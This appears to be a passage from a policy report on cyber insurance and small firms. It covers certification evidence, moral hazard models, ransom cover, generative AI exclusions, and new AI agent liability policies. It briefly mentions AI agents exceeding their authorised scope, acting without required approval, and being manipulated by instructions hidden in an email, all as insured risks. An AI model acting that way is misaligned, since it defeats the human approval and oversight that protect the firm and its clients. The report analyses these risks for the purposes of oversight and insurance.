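DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), published on the day of the minister's speech, gives a lower figure and a clearer comparison. It cites an NCSC finding, based on 2022 claims data, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. Comparing organisations with the same policy is sensible because it removes differences in coverage.

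The two groups still differ in how they got the policy. An eligible certified firm only had to opt in, at no extra cost, while an uncertified firm presumably had to buy the policy, and firms that expect trouble have more reason to buy. A certified firm may also forget its £25,000 of free cover, or claim on a larger policy held elsewhere. Insured firms also don't report every loss to their insurer. One head of cyber security, quoted by SC Media UK, said that with the excess and the likely rise in premiums "it just wasn't going to be economical to make a claim".

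The change from 80% to 92% is another reason for caution. For every 100 claims that uncertified firms would have made, certified firms made 20 by the first figure and 8 by the second. The controls stayed the same, so a change this large within a couple of years suggests that there were few claims or that the comparison group changed.

A 92% reduction is also hard to reconcile with the kinds of claims insurers pay. Fraudulent transfers were 25% of Coalition's British claims in 2024, and none of the five controls stops an employee from believing a forged invoice. If Cyber Essentials prevented every other kind of claim but no fraudulent transfers, it would cut claims by 75%. The free policy may exclude this kind of fraud. A 92% reduction would then be possible, but the figure would not cover one of the most common losses.

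Insurers don't behave as though they believe a certificate removes nine tenths of claims. An insurer that was sure of this could give certified firms a very large discount and still make money, but the brokers and insurers interviewed for *Insuring Resilience* acknowledged that certification doesn't automatically lower premiums.

#### What the evaluation adds

The government's evaluation relied mostly on opinions. Pye Tait, a research company, surveyed 606 organisations that had the certificate or used to have it, and 516 that had never had it. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Pye Tait chose not to count successful attacks, because attacks are infrequent and firms don't always disclose them. Its sample of certified organisations wasn't random, and the company couldn't check in detail how similar the two groups were.

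The evaluation also cites two technical studies by Such and colleagues. The 2015 study found that the controls dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. The 2019 study identified 137 weaknesses across 20 small and medium-sized firms. The controls dealt fully with 69% of those and partly with another 29%. These results make it very likely that a firm with all five controls is safer than one with none. They can't show how many losses the controls prevent, because attackers use some weaknesses far more than others and can commit fraud without a technical weakness.

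Certified organisations thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the certificate, which would mean the scheme changed little. Pye Tait suspects they were overconfident, and some interviewees said the process had revealed gaps they hadn't known about. An outside reviewer who asks for documents is a better check than an unverified application form, so the scheme probably improves security in some firms. Its reach is limited but growing. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 12% of small businesses reported having the certificate, up from 5% a year earlier.

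### Other reasons why firms improve

Organisations most often said they first got the certificate because government contracts required it (35%). A third of all the contracts they had signed in the past year required the certificate. The wealth manager St James's Place requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partners. IASME quotes the company as reporting about 80% fewer security incidents, but there was no comparison group, and attacks may have changed over the same period. A customer or business partner who can withhold all future work has much more power over a small firm than an insurer offering a $300 discount.

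An attack can also prompt a firm to improve its security. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 61% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack did something to prevent another, most often by training staff or changing who did what. This complicates any comparison of insured and uninsured firms, because Ning found that a recent incident also makes a firm more likely to want insurance. If a firm is hacked in March, adopts MFA in April and buys a policy in May, a researcher who sees only the last two events might wrongly credit the insurer with the MFA.

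Some improvements happen without any decision by the firm. The practice's email provider might switch on MFA for every customer, or its IT company might start installing updates overnight. DSIT found that 64% of small businesses had an outside provider for cyber security, a larger share than had any kind of cyber insurance.

In the survey, 43% of micro businesses required MFA in 2025, but only 8% had a specific cyber policy. Even if all those policyholders required MFA, about four fifths of the firms requiring it would have had no such policy. Some of these firms may have adopted MFA to get a cyber add-on, or for an insurance application they later abandoned, but insurers still can't be the main reason the smallest firms use it.

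Among businesses of all sizes, the share using MFA recently rose from 40% to 47% in a year, while the share with any cyber insurance went from 45% to 47%, a change DSIT doesn't treat as meaningful. The increase in MFA didn't depend on insurers gaining new customers, either. Insurers could have put more pressure on existing customers at renewal, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the increase because prices were falling and competition was strong.

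Controls that need continual work became less common in small businesses. The share that had assessed their cyber risks in the past year fell from 48% to 41%, and the share with a business continuity plan that covered cyber security fell from 53% to 44%. Insurers may have relaxed their requirements as premiums fell. The previous year may also have been unusually good, as DSIT notes that the figures had returned to their level of two years before.

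Yearly surveys of this kind can't show whether insured small firms became more secure, because they describe the whole population of firms rather than tracking each one before and after it bought insurance. The British government's Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey does follow organisations over time, but it covers medium and large businesses and high-income charities, according to GRC Solutions, so it leaves out firms with fewer than 50 staff.

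### How many small firms insurers could have changed

The British surveys support a rough upper estimate. Of 100 firms with 10 to 49 staff, about 15 have a specific cyber policy. If the 65% from *Insuring Resilience* applies to them, ten would have had to meet security requirements, and five of those would have spent £5,000 or more to do so. Of 100 micro firms, eight have a policy, and by the same calculation two or three would have spent that much.

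The first number in this chain is fairly reliable. The second rests on 68 insured firms that were probably larger and more interested in security than most, and the third rests on 44 of those firms. It is uncertain whether the money went on controls that work, although there is a good case that prompt updates do. The surveys didn't measure how many of the five firms would have made the same improvements anyway, but the evidence on contracts and past attacks suggests that some would have. The estimate also leaves out firms that improved in response to a warning during the year, or to a question on the form that wasn't a condition of cover.

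Coalition could measure the missing number better than any survey. It scans businesses when they ask for a quote, and it evidently tracks some that don't buy, since it knows that 614 of them were later attacked. If it scanned both groups again a year later, it could compare how many buyers and non-buyers had fixed the same problem. The two groups would still differ in how much they cared about security, but every firm in the comparison would have started with the same known weakness.

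## Whether cover makes firms less careful

Some firms may have become less secure because they had insurance. Early advocates of cyber insurance had expected insured firms to protect themselves better in order to pay lower premiums, as Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan argued in *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance*. Economists have a simple model of when insurance has that effect and when it makes firms less careful, which they call moral hazard.

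### The standard model

A firm chooses a level of care *e*, which costs it *c*(*e*). More care lowers *p*(*e*), the chance of a loss *L*. If the loss occurs, the insurer pays a share *s* of it. *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (Shavell, 1979) separates the case where the insurer cannot observe care from the case where it can.

An insurer that can't observe care has to charge the same premium whatever the firm does. The premium then has no bearing on the firm's choice, and a firm that looks only at average costs picks the level of care that minimises

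*c*(*e*) + (1 − *s*)*p*(*e*)*L*

It pays the full cost of care but weighs only its own share of the loss. An insurer that can observe care can charge *s* × *p*(*e*)*L*, the claims it expects from that particular firm. Adding this premium to the firm's other costs gives

*c*(*e*) + *p*(*e*)*L*

The insurer's share has dropped out, so the firm weighs the whole loss, just as it would without insurance.

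Suppose an AI agent prepares payments at an American accountancy practice. Having a partner approve each payment would cost $3,000 a year in the partner's time and cut the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss from 6% to 2%. The table gives the practice's average yearly cost, excluding the basic premium.

| Situation | Keeps approval | Drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| 80% cover, flat premium | $3,400 | $1,200 |
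| 80% cover, $2,200 discount for approval | $1,200 | $1,200 |

Without insurance, approval saves the practice $4,000 in expected losses, so the practice keeps it. With 80% cover and a flat premium, approval saves the practice only $800, which is $2,200 less than it costs, so the practice drops it. The practice would keep approval if doing so earned a premium discount of more than $2,200.

The insurer can afford that discount because approval saves it $3,200 a year in expected claims. This leaves it $1,000 per policy, so checking that the partner really approves payments must cost less than that. The $1,000 is the net value of approval, $4,000 in avoided losses minus $3,000 in time, and it would be the same whether the insurer covered 50% of the loss or 95%. If a safeguard's benefits only slightly exceed its costs, the insurer can't afford an expensive check.

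These odds are invented, and lower odds would change the answer. Coalition's smallest customers made about 1.2 claims per 100 policies in 2025. If approval cut the chance of a loss from 1.2% to 0.4%, it would save an average of $800 a year, so it would not be worth $3,000, whether or not the firm had insurance.

The practice would also lose money in ways that no policy covers, such as when clients leave. If these losses came to $55,000 or more on top of its 20% share, the practice would keep approval even with a flat premium. Moral hazard is therefore strongest where insurance covers nearly all of a firm's losses.

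### Leaving part of the loss with the firm

If insurance covers a firm's whole loss and the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is, the firm has no financial reason to avoid an accident. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) conclude that competitive markets therefore typically offer only partial insurance. Insurers can do this with deductibles, and some policies also make the firm pay a percentage of the whole loss.

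A small firm may not have enough cash for either to work. If the practice's only share of the loss were a $5,000 deductible, approval would save it 4% of $5,000, or $200 a year. The deductible would have to be $75,000 for approval to save it $3,000 a year. A practice with $20,000 in the bank could not pay that, so the policy would be of little use to it.

A percentage share gives a firm more reason than a deductible does to switch off a malfunctioning agent quickly. Once a loss has passed the deductible, the firm saves nothing by limiting it further, whereas a firm that pays 20% of every loss still saves 20 cents for each dollar of damage it prevents. But 20% of a $400,000 loss is $80,000, and a percentage share has no ceiling unless the policy sets one.

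Insurers in the Netherlands chose low deductibles. *The Law & Economics of Cyber Insurance Contracts*, by Nieuwesteeg, Visscher and de Waard, draws on offers requested from nine insurers around 2015 for six small and medium-sized firms, three real and three invented, including a bakery and a tax adviser. Most deductibles were between 0.5% and 1% of the insured amount. On €250,000 of cover, that is at most €2,500. In the example above, a deductible of that size would make approval worth about €100 a year.

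Nieuwesteeg and colleagues argue that small firms would be better off with high deductibles and high limits, because they can absorb small losses themselves and need insurance for the large ones. The policies had low deductibles and low limits, with caps of €250,000 to €1 million for small companies.

Deductibles usually applied to each incident, which could matter a lot for AI agents because they can repeat a mistake. If an agent sends ten payments of $4,000 to the wrong account and the policy treats them as one incident, a firm with a $5,000 deductible receives $35,000. If the policy treats them as ten incidents, the firm receives nothing because each loss is below the deductible.

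An insurer can also make precautions a condition of cover. Only two of the seven Dutch policies the study compared did so. ACE required weekly backups, with a copy kept outside the firm and safe from fire and water. AIG required "reasonable steps" to meet the standards on its application form, and a test of data recovery every six months. Neither tied the premium to these measures, and none of the insurers gave a discount for years without a claim.

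A condition costs the firm little cash in an ordinary year. In the example, the practice would pay only the $3,000 for approval. But if a partner skips approval on the one day it matters, the insurer could refuse to pay any of the $100,000. For a firm with little cash, breaking a condition could be worse than having a large deductible, because the firm could have to bear the entire loss.

### Less prevention, better response

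A careful firm tries to prevent incidents and also limits the damage when one happens, and insurance may encourage the latter. Hui, Hui and Yue model both mathematically in *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services*. In their model, a firm first invests in prevention and then, if a breach happens, decides how much to spend on responding to it.

In the model, insurance pays a share of all response costs but covers only some kinds of loss. In a numerical example loosely based on the 2013 breach at the retailer Target, the insurer pays 72% of response costs and 72% of a fifth of the losses. An extra dollar spent on response therefore costs the firm 28 cents, while each dollar of loss avoided still saves it about 86 cents, so the firm spends more on response than it would without insurance.

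The firm also spends less on prevention, for the same reason as in the standard model. In the example, prevention falls by 63%, spending on response rises to 3.7 times its former level, the remaining expected loss falls by about 2%, and the firm ends up richer.

That last result doesn't show that insurance leaves everyone better off. The premium in the example is $150,000, but the other figures imply that the insurer would expect to pay out about $22 million. The firm gains because the insurer is selling the policy for far less than it expects to pay out. The total cost of prevention, response and remaining losses, whoever pays for them, rises by about 41%. The example was meant to illustrate the mechanism, and its parameters are admittedly arbitrary.

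A later version of the model corrects this by assuming that the insurer sees how much the firm has invested in prevention and charges a fair price for the remaining risk. Prevention then fell in 46% of the cases that the researchers calculated. These cases are combinations of assumptions, so the figure doesn't estimate the share of real firms that would take less care. The results support the main point of the standard model, that the effect of insurance on prevention depends on whether the price depends on how much care the firm takes.

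Insurance also reduced spending on preparing for a breach, such as planning how to keep the business running, because the insurer paid only for work done afterwards. The equivalent for a firm with an AI agent would be a policy that pays specialists to reconstruct what the agent did but doesn't encourage the firm to keep the records those specialists would need.

### Security that benefits other firms

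A firm's security also affects others, since a criminal who gets into the firm's email can use it to attack clients. In *Competitive Cyber-Insurance and Internet Security*, Shetty and colleagues model users whose chance of damage depends on both their own security and that of the whole network.

In the first model, insurers cannot observe each user's security. Under most assumptions, no insurance market exists. Where one does, policies cover only a small part of the damage, and the network is less secure than without insurance. In the second model, insurers can observe every user's security and enforce any requirement at no cost. Users get full cover and are better off, but in most cases network security still gets worse.

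This is surprising because perfect observation solves the problem in Shavell's model. A likely explanation is that competing insurers have to offer the policy that suits the customer best, so they have no reason to demand security whose benefits go to other people. A firm that fears a ruinous loss may also spend more on security than its average losses justify, for example $5,000 on a safeguard that saves $4,000. Once it has full cover, it can stop this extra spending, and everyone connected to it loses the added protection.

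*Modeling and pricing cybersecurity insurance with information asymmetry* (Hu, Ren and Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which discounts increase a firm's effort, while generous cover and good protection at neighbouring firms reduce it. Firms free-ride on their neighbours' protection even without insurance.

How much of this applies to AI agents depends on the incident. If an agent overwrites a client's records, the damage is limited to the practice and the client. If a criminal takes over the agent and uses it to send convincing messages to hundreds of other firms, the network model fits much better.

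### Ransom payments are a separate problem

Ransomware insurance can change the criminal's behaviour as well as the firm's. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, leaves out moral hazard and studies how cover affects the size of the ransom.

Suppose a firm would lose $100,000 by refusing to pay, and the criminal could sell its data for $20,000. An uninsured firm with enough money would pay up to $100,000, so the criminal demands that. With insurance, the most the firm will pay is

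loss from refusing + cover for the ransom − cover for the loss from refusing

If the policy covers the full $100,000 loss from refusing and $20,000 of ransom, the most the firm would pay is $20,000. A criminal who can see the policy has no reason to ask for more. Insurance has reduced the ransom by 80%, because refusing no longer leaves the firm with a loss.

If criminals can't see the policy, they demand what they think insurers will cover, while insurers set their cover by the demands they expect. Any ransom from $20,000 to $100,000 can then persist as long as both sides expect it.

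This becomes harmful when firms are short of cash. A firm with $40,000 and no access to insurance can pay at most that, however much it would lose by refusing. If insurers exist and the usual ransom settles at $70,000, criminals earn more than before. Firms can be worse off too. An uninsured firm now faces a demand it can't meet and loses the full $100,000, so a dominant insurer can charge more for cover.

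Perdikakis recommends capping ransom cover at what the firm could have paid by itself, and does not recommend banning it. The case for a cap seems even stronger for small firms than it is in the model. The model's best policy covers every loss from refusing to pay, but a cheap policy with a low limit may not. If a policy covered $50,000 of the ransom and only $30,000 of the loss from refusing, the most a firm would be willing to pay would rise from $100,000 to $120,000.

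Perdikakis supports the assumptions with evidence that sophisticated gangs search a victim's network for its insurance policy and accounts, but the predicted effects on ransoms are theoretical. They also concern extortion, so they are weak evidence about whether an insured firm would supervise an AI agent less closely.

### What happened in insured companies

There is much less evidence on how real firms behave once they have cover, and most of it concerns large companies. *Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023) examined American listed companies in the S&P 1500 index. Those whose annual reports indicated that they had cyber insurance had about 2.6 times the odds of a breach, after adjusting for size, industry and several financial measures. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from barely above 1 to more than 6.

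Oyima-Antseleve suspects that insured companies had become complacent but acknowledges that the correlation doesn't prove it, since adverse selection, in which riskier companies are more likely to buy insurance, would produce the same pattern. The study also found no clear rise in technology spending at insured companies facing higher risk, but it had to estimate that spending from general overheads and research budgets, which include much besides security. In the analysis that linked insurance to breaches, the companies' outside security scores were unrelated to breaches. If insured companies were breached more often because they took less care, worse scores should have gone with more breaches, unless the scores measured care badly.

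A second study, *Do Auditors Consider Cybersecurity Insurance in Pricing Audits?* (2026), found no link in either direction between disclosing cyber insurance and breaches the following year. It used 61,227 yearly observations of listed companies from 2008 to 2018, but only 1,043 came from companies that had disclosed cover. About 0.5% of all observations included a breach. At that rate, the insured group would have had around five breaches, so few that the study could easily have missed a large effect. It also counted companies as uninsured if they had bought cover without disclosing it.

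Ning's analysis of a broker's clients found no rise in risk after they bought cover. It is the most relevant of the three studies because Ning tried to separate the effect of buying cover from the reasons for buying it. Together, the studies give little support to the idea that cyber insurance makes firms much more careless, but they can't rule out a modest effect, especially in very small firms.

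### What less care would look like with an AI agent

If insurance made a practice less careful, the change would probably be gradual. The practice might let the agent read a second mailbox, then give it access to the bank account. A partner who used to approve every payment might approve only those above $1,000, and later only those above $5,000. Or the partner might keep clicking "approve" without reading anything, which would look the same as careful review on an application form.

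Moral hazard could be stronger with AI agent safeguards than with ordinary security. A firm that cancels its backup service saves only the subscription fee. Approving an agent's work takes up staff time that the firm bought the agent to save, so the firm is tempted every day to stop doing it.

The practice could also keep all its safeguards and give the agent more work. In the example, approval reduces the chance of a loss to 2%. If the agent then prepares three times as many payments, each as risky as before, the chance rises to about 6%, the same as if the partner had dropped approval. An insurer that asks only about approval would miss this added risk. If it could get reliable figures, it could charge by the number or value of payments, as some car insurers charge by the mile.

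Giving the agent more work can be worthwhile, for example if the extra payments save the practice $10,000 in staff time and add $4,000 in expected losses. But with a flat premium and 80% cover, the practice would bear only $800 of the extra losses, so it would make the payments even if they saved only $1,000.

All this assumes that the practice was careful before it bought cover. Many small firms have little digital security, and many of those with agents have probably never discussed what the agent may do. A partner who thinks the chance of a loss is 1%, and that approval would cut it by two-thirds, expects approval to save about $670 a year, so they won't spend $3,000 on it with or without insurance. If a firm has no approval rule, cover can't weaken it, but an insurer could require one as a condition of cover.

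The overall effect therefore depends on how many firms already require approval. Suppose 300 of 1,000 firms do, and cover leads 100 of them to drop it. If 140 of the other 700 adopt approval to meet the insurer's condition, the total rises by 40. If 800 firms had required approval at the start, the same proportions would mean about 267 firms dropping it and 40 adopting it, so the total would fall by about 227.

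Small firms today are probably closer to the first case. But the gain depends on the insurer asking about agents, which doesn't happen with silent cover. Safety is worst when a firm's existing policy happens to pay for an agent's mistakes, because the firm then has less reason to be careful and no new rules to follow. Even a firm that has agreed to a rule may not follow it, so the insurer also needs some way to check.

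### Harm that a small firm could never pay for

The standard model also assumes that an uninsured firm pays for all the damage it causes. Nieuwesteeg and colleagues point out that small firms have relatively few assets but may cause substantial damage to others.

Suppose the practice is a limited company with assets of $50,000, and its agent could send $400,000 of its clients' money to a criminal. Approval again costs $3,000 and cuts the chance from 6% to 2%, which would save the clients $16,000 a year on average. But an uninsured practice can lose only its $50,000, so approval would save it $2,000 a year, less than it costs, and the practice has no financial reason to require it. Partners who are personally liable, or who could lose their licence to practise, would have more reason to do so.

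This incentive is already so weak that insurance can't weaken it much further, and insurance could improve matters considerably. An insurer that covered the full $400,000 would save $16,000 a year in expected claims if the practice approved payments. After giving the practice a $3,000 discount to pay for approval, the insurer could spend up to $13,000 on checking, compared with $1,000 in the earlier example.

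It would be hard to get the practice to buy the policy. The practice expects to lose $3,000 a year without insurance or approval. With approval, a premium that only covered expected claims would be $8,000, and approval itself would add $3,000, for a total of $11,000. Most of that money would protect the clients, so a practice that thinks only of its own costs would not buy the policy.

Clients could refuse to deal with an uninsured practice, or the law could make cover compulsory. Either would help clients get their money back, up to the policy's limit. But if the premium were flat and the policy had no conditions, the practice would still have no financial reason to approve the agent's payments, and the agent would be no safer.

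## AI agent cover sold to small firms

Silent cover for AI agents is still common. Most American insurers' policies did not address AI in September 2026, according to Rosanes's *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (2026). This could lead to disputes over which policy should pay for an agent's mistake. But insurers are starting to address AI explicitly, as Lyons explains in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026).

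### Which existing policy would pay

An American version of the accountancy practice might have two other relevant policies besides professional liability and cyber insurance. General liability insurance covers claims by others for bodily injury, damage to physical property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and invasion of privacy. Crime insurance covers stolen money.

Chubb argues in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* that AI mostly changes how a loss happens, and that the usual policy still applies. A chatbot that leaks personal information causes a cyber loss, and a model that gives wrong advice may cause a professional liability loss. The table applies this to five mistakes the practice's agent could make.

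| The agent's mistake | Most likely policy | The insurer's possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Files a client's tax return using last year's rates | Professional liability | The policy excludes work done with AI |
| Sends one client's tax return to another | Cyber | Nobody broke in, and the agent was allowed to use the file |
| Overwrites the practice's own records | Cyber | The system didn't fail, and the agent was allowed to edit them |
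| Pays the practice's money to a fraudster | Crime | The practice had authorised the agent to make payments |
| Posts a false statement about a competitor | General liability | The policy excludes generative AI |

The payment to a fraudster may be the hardest to recover. Chubb advises brokers to check whether an exclusion for an "authorised instruction" could stop a claim. Insurers use such exclusions to avoid covering transfers the customer ordered, and an agent with access to the bank account arguably orders transfers on the customer's behalf. Many firms also have no crime policy.

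Policies can overlap as well as leave gaps. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists cyber, professional and general liability policies as possible cover for a privacy claim over biometric technology. If a small firm has two of these from different insurers, each insurer can argue that the other should pay.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reproduces a chart of 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate insurance. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in 9 and excluded in 90. These counts make cover look scarcer than it is, because a firm needs only one policy to pay for a loss, and general liability insurance, for example, isn't meant to cover patent disputes. But a small firm with only two or three of the eight policies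 would have more gaps than the chart suggests.

The practice can't rely on the AI company to pay, either. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap OpenAI's liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400. AI companies often accept more responsibility for intellectual property claims, but these are a small part of an accountant's risk.

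### The exclusions of 2025 and 2026

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them.

| Form | Applies to | Removes cover for |
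|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. An agent built on a language model easily fits that definition.

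The exclusion's wording is broad because AI need not be the main cause of the harm. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes describes a builder who uses AI only for one estimate. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that an insurer may refuse to pay when an error in a technical drawing made with AI contributes to an injury, even if staff reviewed and approved the drawing.

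The ISO forms would change little for the accountancy practice, because general liability insurance was never likely to pay for a misdirected payment or a wrong tax return. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a more worrying exclusion for professional liability and two other kinds of policy. It removes cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a practice might lose cover because a client alleges that AI was involved. The exclusion also applies when the policyholder fails to recognise content that someone else made with AI. If a fraudster used a chatbot to write a fake invoice, the insurer could try to refuse a claim from a practice that used no AI.

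Courts may interpret these clauses more narrowly than insurers would like. A coverage lawyer told Insurance Journal that, as of July 2026, no leading case had settled how broadly the clauses apply.

### How many small firms have an exclusion

Nobody has published the share of small-firm policies that exclude AI. The best available figures are counts of insurers' filings with state regulators. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026. According to Rosanes, 2,369 of these were in force, and 3,955 were for types of policy that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

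Each record is a filing, not a policy. An insurer that files the same form in 40 states could account for 40 records, even if it never adds the form to a policy. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls such forms a "back-pocket tool" that insurers may apply only to particular customers. A Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

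The most widely quoted figure comes from the news site The Information, which, according to CSIS, reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Big “I” reports that regulators approved just over 41% of filings from roughly the first four months of 2026 and rejected less than 1%. The two figures may be compatible if they cover different insurers and many of the filings Big “I” counted were still awaiting a decision. For example, if regulators had decided only 42 of every 100 filings and approved 41, their approval rate for decided filings would be about 98%. Both figures show that regulators rarely object, but neither shows how many firms have lost cover.

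### What the exclusions do to a firm's incentives

When a policy excludes a loss, the firm bears all of it and so has more reason to be careful, just as the uninsured practice in the earlier example had a reason to keep approving payments.

This works only if the practice knows about the exclusion and could afford the loss. A partner who doesn't read the renewal papers will act as if the firm is covered until the insurer refuses a claim. The exclusion also applies equally to a firm that checks every payment and one that checks none, so the firm learns nothing from it about which safeguards matter. Big “I” reports that Insuraviews, a company that analyses insurers' filings, expects some insurers to make exceptions for AI use that the firm discloses and can document. Such an exception would give firms a direct reason to keep records.

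CSIS argues that insurers have become the main regulator of AI use in the United States, and that they are "regulating by withdrawal" because they exclude AI without offering cover to firms that meet a standard. It adds that uninsurable activities are effectively prohibited for many businesses. This may be true of a contractor whose customers demand proof of insurance, but it is much less convincing for most small firms. Most small firms worldwide have no cyber insurance and still use computers, so those that lose cover for their AI agents will probably keep using the agents.

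CSIS also says that insurers' requirements determined what corporate security looked like in practice, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that insurers never developed the means of verification they needed to "discipline risk rather than merely price it". The evidence from small firms fits the latter view better. For example, most of the smallest British firms that require MFA have no specific cyber insurance policy.

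### HSB's AI liability cover

HSB, a specialist insurer owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized firms in March 2026. Cowbell, an American cyber insurer, announced a policy in November for firms with AI agents. The table compares what the two have made public.

| | HSB | Cowbell |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Claim for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury from the firm's use of AI | An "AI Incident", such as an agent acting without required approval |
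| Pays the firm's own losses | No | Yes |
| Pays claims by others | Yes | Yes |
| Limit | Up to $100,000 without referral to HSB; any higher limit not stated | Not announced |
| Exclusions | None listed in the announcement or on the product page | Not announced |
| Sold through | Other insurers' business policies | Wholesale brokers, from 1 January 2027 |
| Safeguards required | None named | None named, but Cowbell scores the firm's oversight of AI |

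HSB designed its cover for claims that general liability policies exclude. It pays for legal defence, settlements and court judgments. In one of HSB's examples, an employee at an appliance shop uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the dishwasher then floods a customer's home. HSB's product page also includes examples of a cleaning robot that hits a shopper and a copyright claim over AI-generated images.

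None of these examples involves an agent losing money. HSB's cover might pay for one of the three accidents the practice originally risked, sending a client's tax return to the wrong person, if the client sued for invasion of privacy. It probably wouldn't pay for overwritten records, because general liability policies don't usually treat data as physical property. It wouldn't pay for money sent to a fraudster, because that is a purely financial loss.

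A small firm can get the cover only through a business policy from an insurer that has chosen to offer it, not directly from HSB. Jones's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* lists it as available in all US states and reports that partner insurers have full authority to approve limits up to $100,000. HSB's public material doesn't mention an application form, a question about human approval or a discount for any safeguard. Partner insurers could ask their own questions, but the cover resembles the cheap cyber add-ons that many firms get without much underwriting.

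In *AI liability emerges as “the new cyber” for SMEs*, Timothy Zeilman, who oversees HSB's products, says HSB would ideally work with insurers that exclude AI and then want to "write back" some cover. A firm whose insurer does both ends up with roughly the cover it had before, probably with a lower limit for AI. This improves on silent cover because the insurer knows it covers AI and can charge for it, but it gives the firm no new reason to supervise its AI.

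### Cowbell's policy for AI agents

Cowbell's policy is much closer to what the practice needs. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the events that count as an AI Incident, such as when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval, exposes data, produces inaccurate or unsafe outputs, or fails to operate within established controls. Manipulation by an attacker, unstable behaviour, gradual changes in a model's performance and algorithmic discrimination can also count.

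After an incident, the policy may pay for several of the firm's own losses:

- investigating what happened, isolating the AI tool and preserving evidence
- correcting or withdrawing wrong output and telling the people who received it
- money the firm can't recover after manipulation, an unapproved action or a control failure
- AI usage charges that an agent runs up by repeating a task or ignoring a spending limit
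- usage charges that criminals run up with stolen login details

It may also pay some regulatory fines, where the law allows, and claims by others, including those for discrimination, copyright infringement, injury and property damage.

Cowbell will sell the policy through wholesale brokers, who deal with the practice's broker rather than the practice itself. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy will be "non-admitted", so the insurer doesn't need the usual state-by-state approval of its wording and prices. This lets Cowbell change the policy quickly, but researchers won't be able to study its prices through the kind of filings that Romanosky and colleagues used for cyber insurance.

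#### What Cowbell measures

Cowbell will use three scores alongside its other underwriting information. Cowbell describes them as follows:

- **Observability** measures whether the firm knows which AI systems it has, what they can reach, and whether a person can review, interrupt or reverse their decisions.
- **Autonomy** covers how much authority a system has, how reliable it is, and how well it resists manipulation, for example by instructions hidden in an email.
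- **Governance** covers documentation, access controls, testing and whether the firm follows published standards for managing AI.

These are sensible things to measure, and they include human oversight, which cyber insurance application forms never needed to cover. Cowbell also offers software connectors that collect data during the year from a firm's AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If the practice gave its agent access to the bank account in March, a connector might reveal this long before renewal.

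The connectors may be less useful for a firm like the practice, which rents its agent from a software vendor. The vendor has the account with the AI company, so a connector to the practice's own accounts might miss the agent. Few 15-person firms simulate attacks on their AI or follow an international management standard, so unless Cowbell adapts the governance score to small firms, the score may reflect a firm's size more than how careful it is.

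Cowbell doesn't specify a minimum score or a discount for a better one. It suggests that better practices may improve a firm's "insurability over time". A partner deciding whether to spend $3,000 a year on approving payments can't tell how much the premium would fall.

#### A firm that never wrote down a scope

Two of Cowbell's triggers apply only if the firm has already set rules for its agent. One is for an agent that exceeds its authorised scope, and the other is for an agent that acts without required approval. Many small firms have probably never written down such rules.

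Suppose the practice's agent can make payments by itself. It misreads an invoice and pays a supplier $40,000 instead of $4,000, and the supplier goes bankrupt before returning the extra $36,000. The outcome could depend on what the practice had done beforehand.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| The bank blocks payments over $10,000 | The payment fails and there is no loss |
| A written rule requires a partner's approval, but the agent can pay without it | The agent acted without required approval, so the policy probably pays |
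| No rule or limit | The agent made an error within its authority, so the insurer may dispute the claim |

The firm without a rule could still argue that it is covered. An inaccurate output counts as an AI Incident, so Cowbell might pay to investigate and correct the error. But Cowbell mentions only manipulation, unapproved actions and control failures when it describes its cover for lost money. It could argue that none of these happened, and the firm could reply that nobody ever approved a $40,000 payment. American courts usually interpret ambiguous policy wording in the customer's favour, so the firm might win, but only after a dispute it can hardly afford.

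If the insurer's reading is right, a written rule could be worth $36,000 to the practice. That is a strong reason to spend an hour writing one, and a partner who does so may notice that the agent has far too much access. But the practice would benefit under the policy even if nothing enforced the rule. An unenforced rule would only help the practice claim for a loss that a bank limit would prevent.

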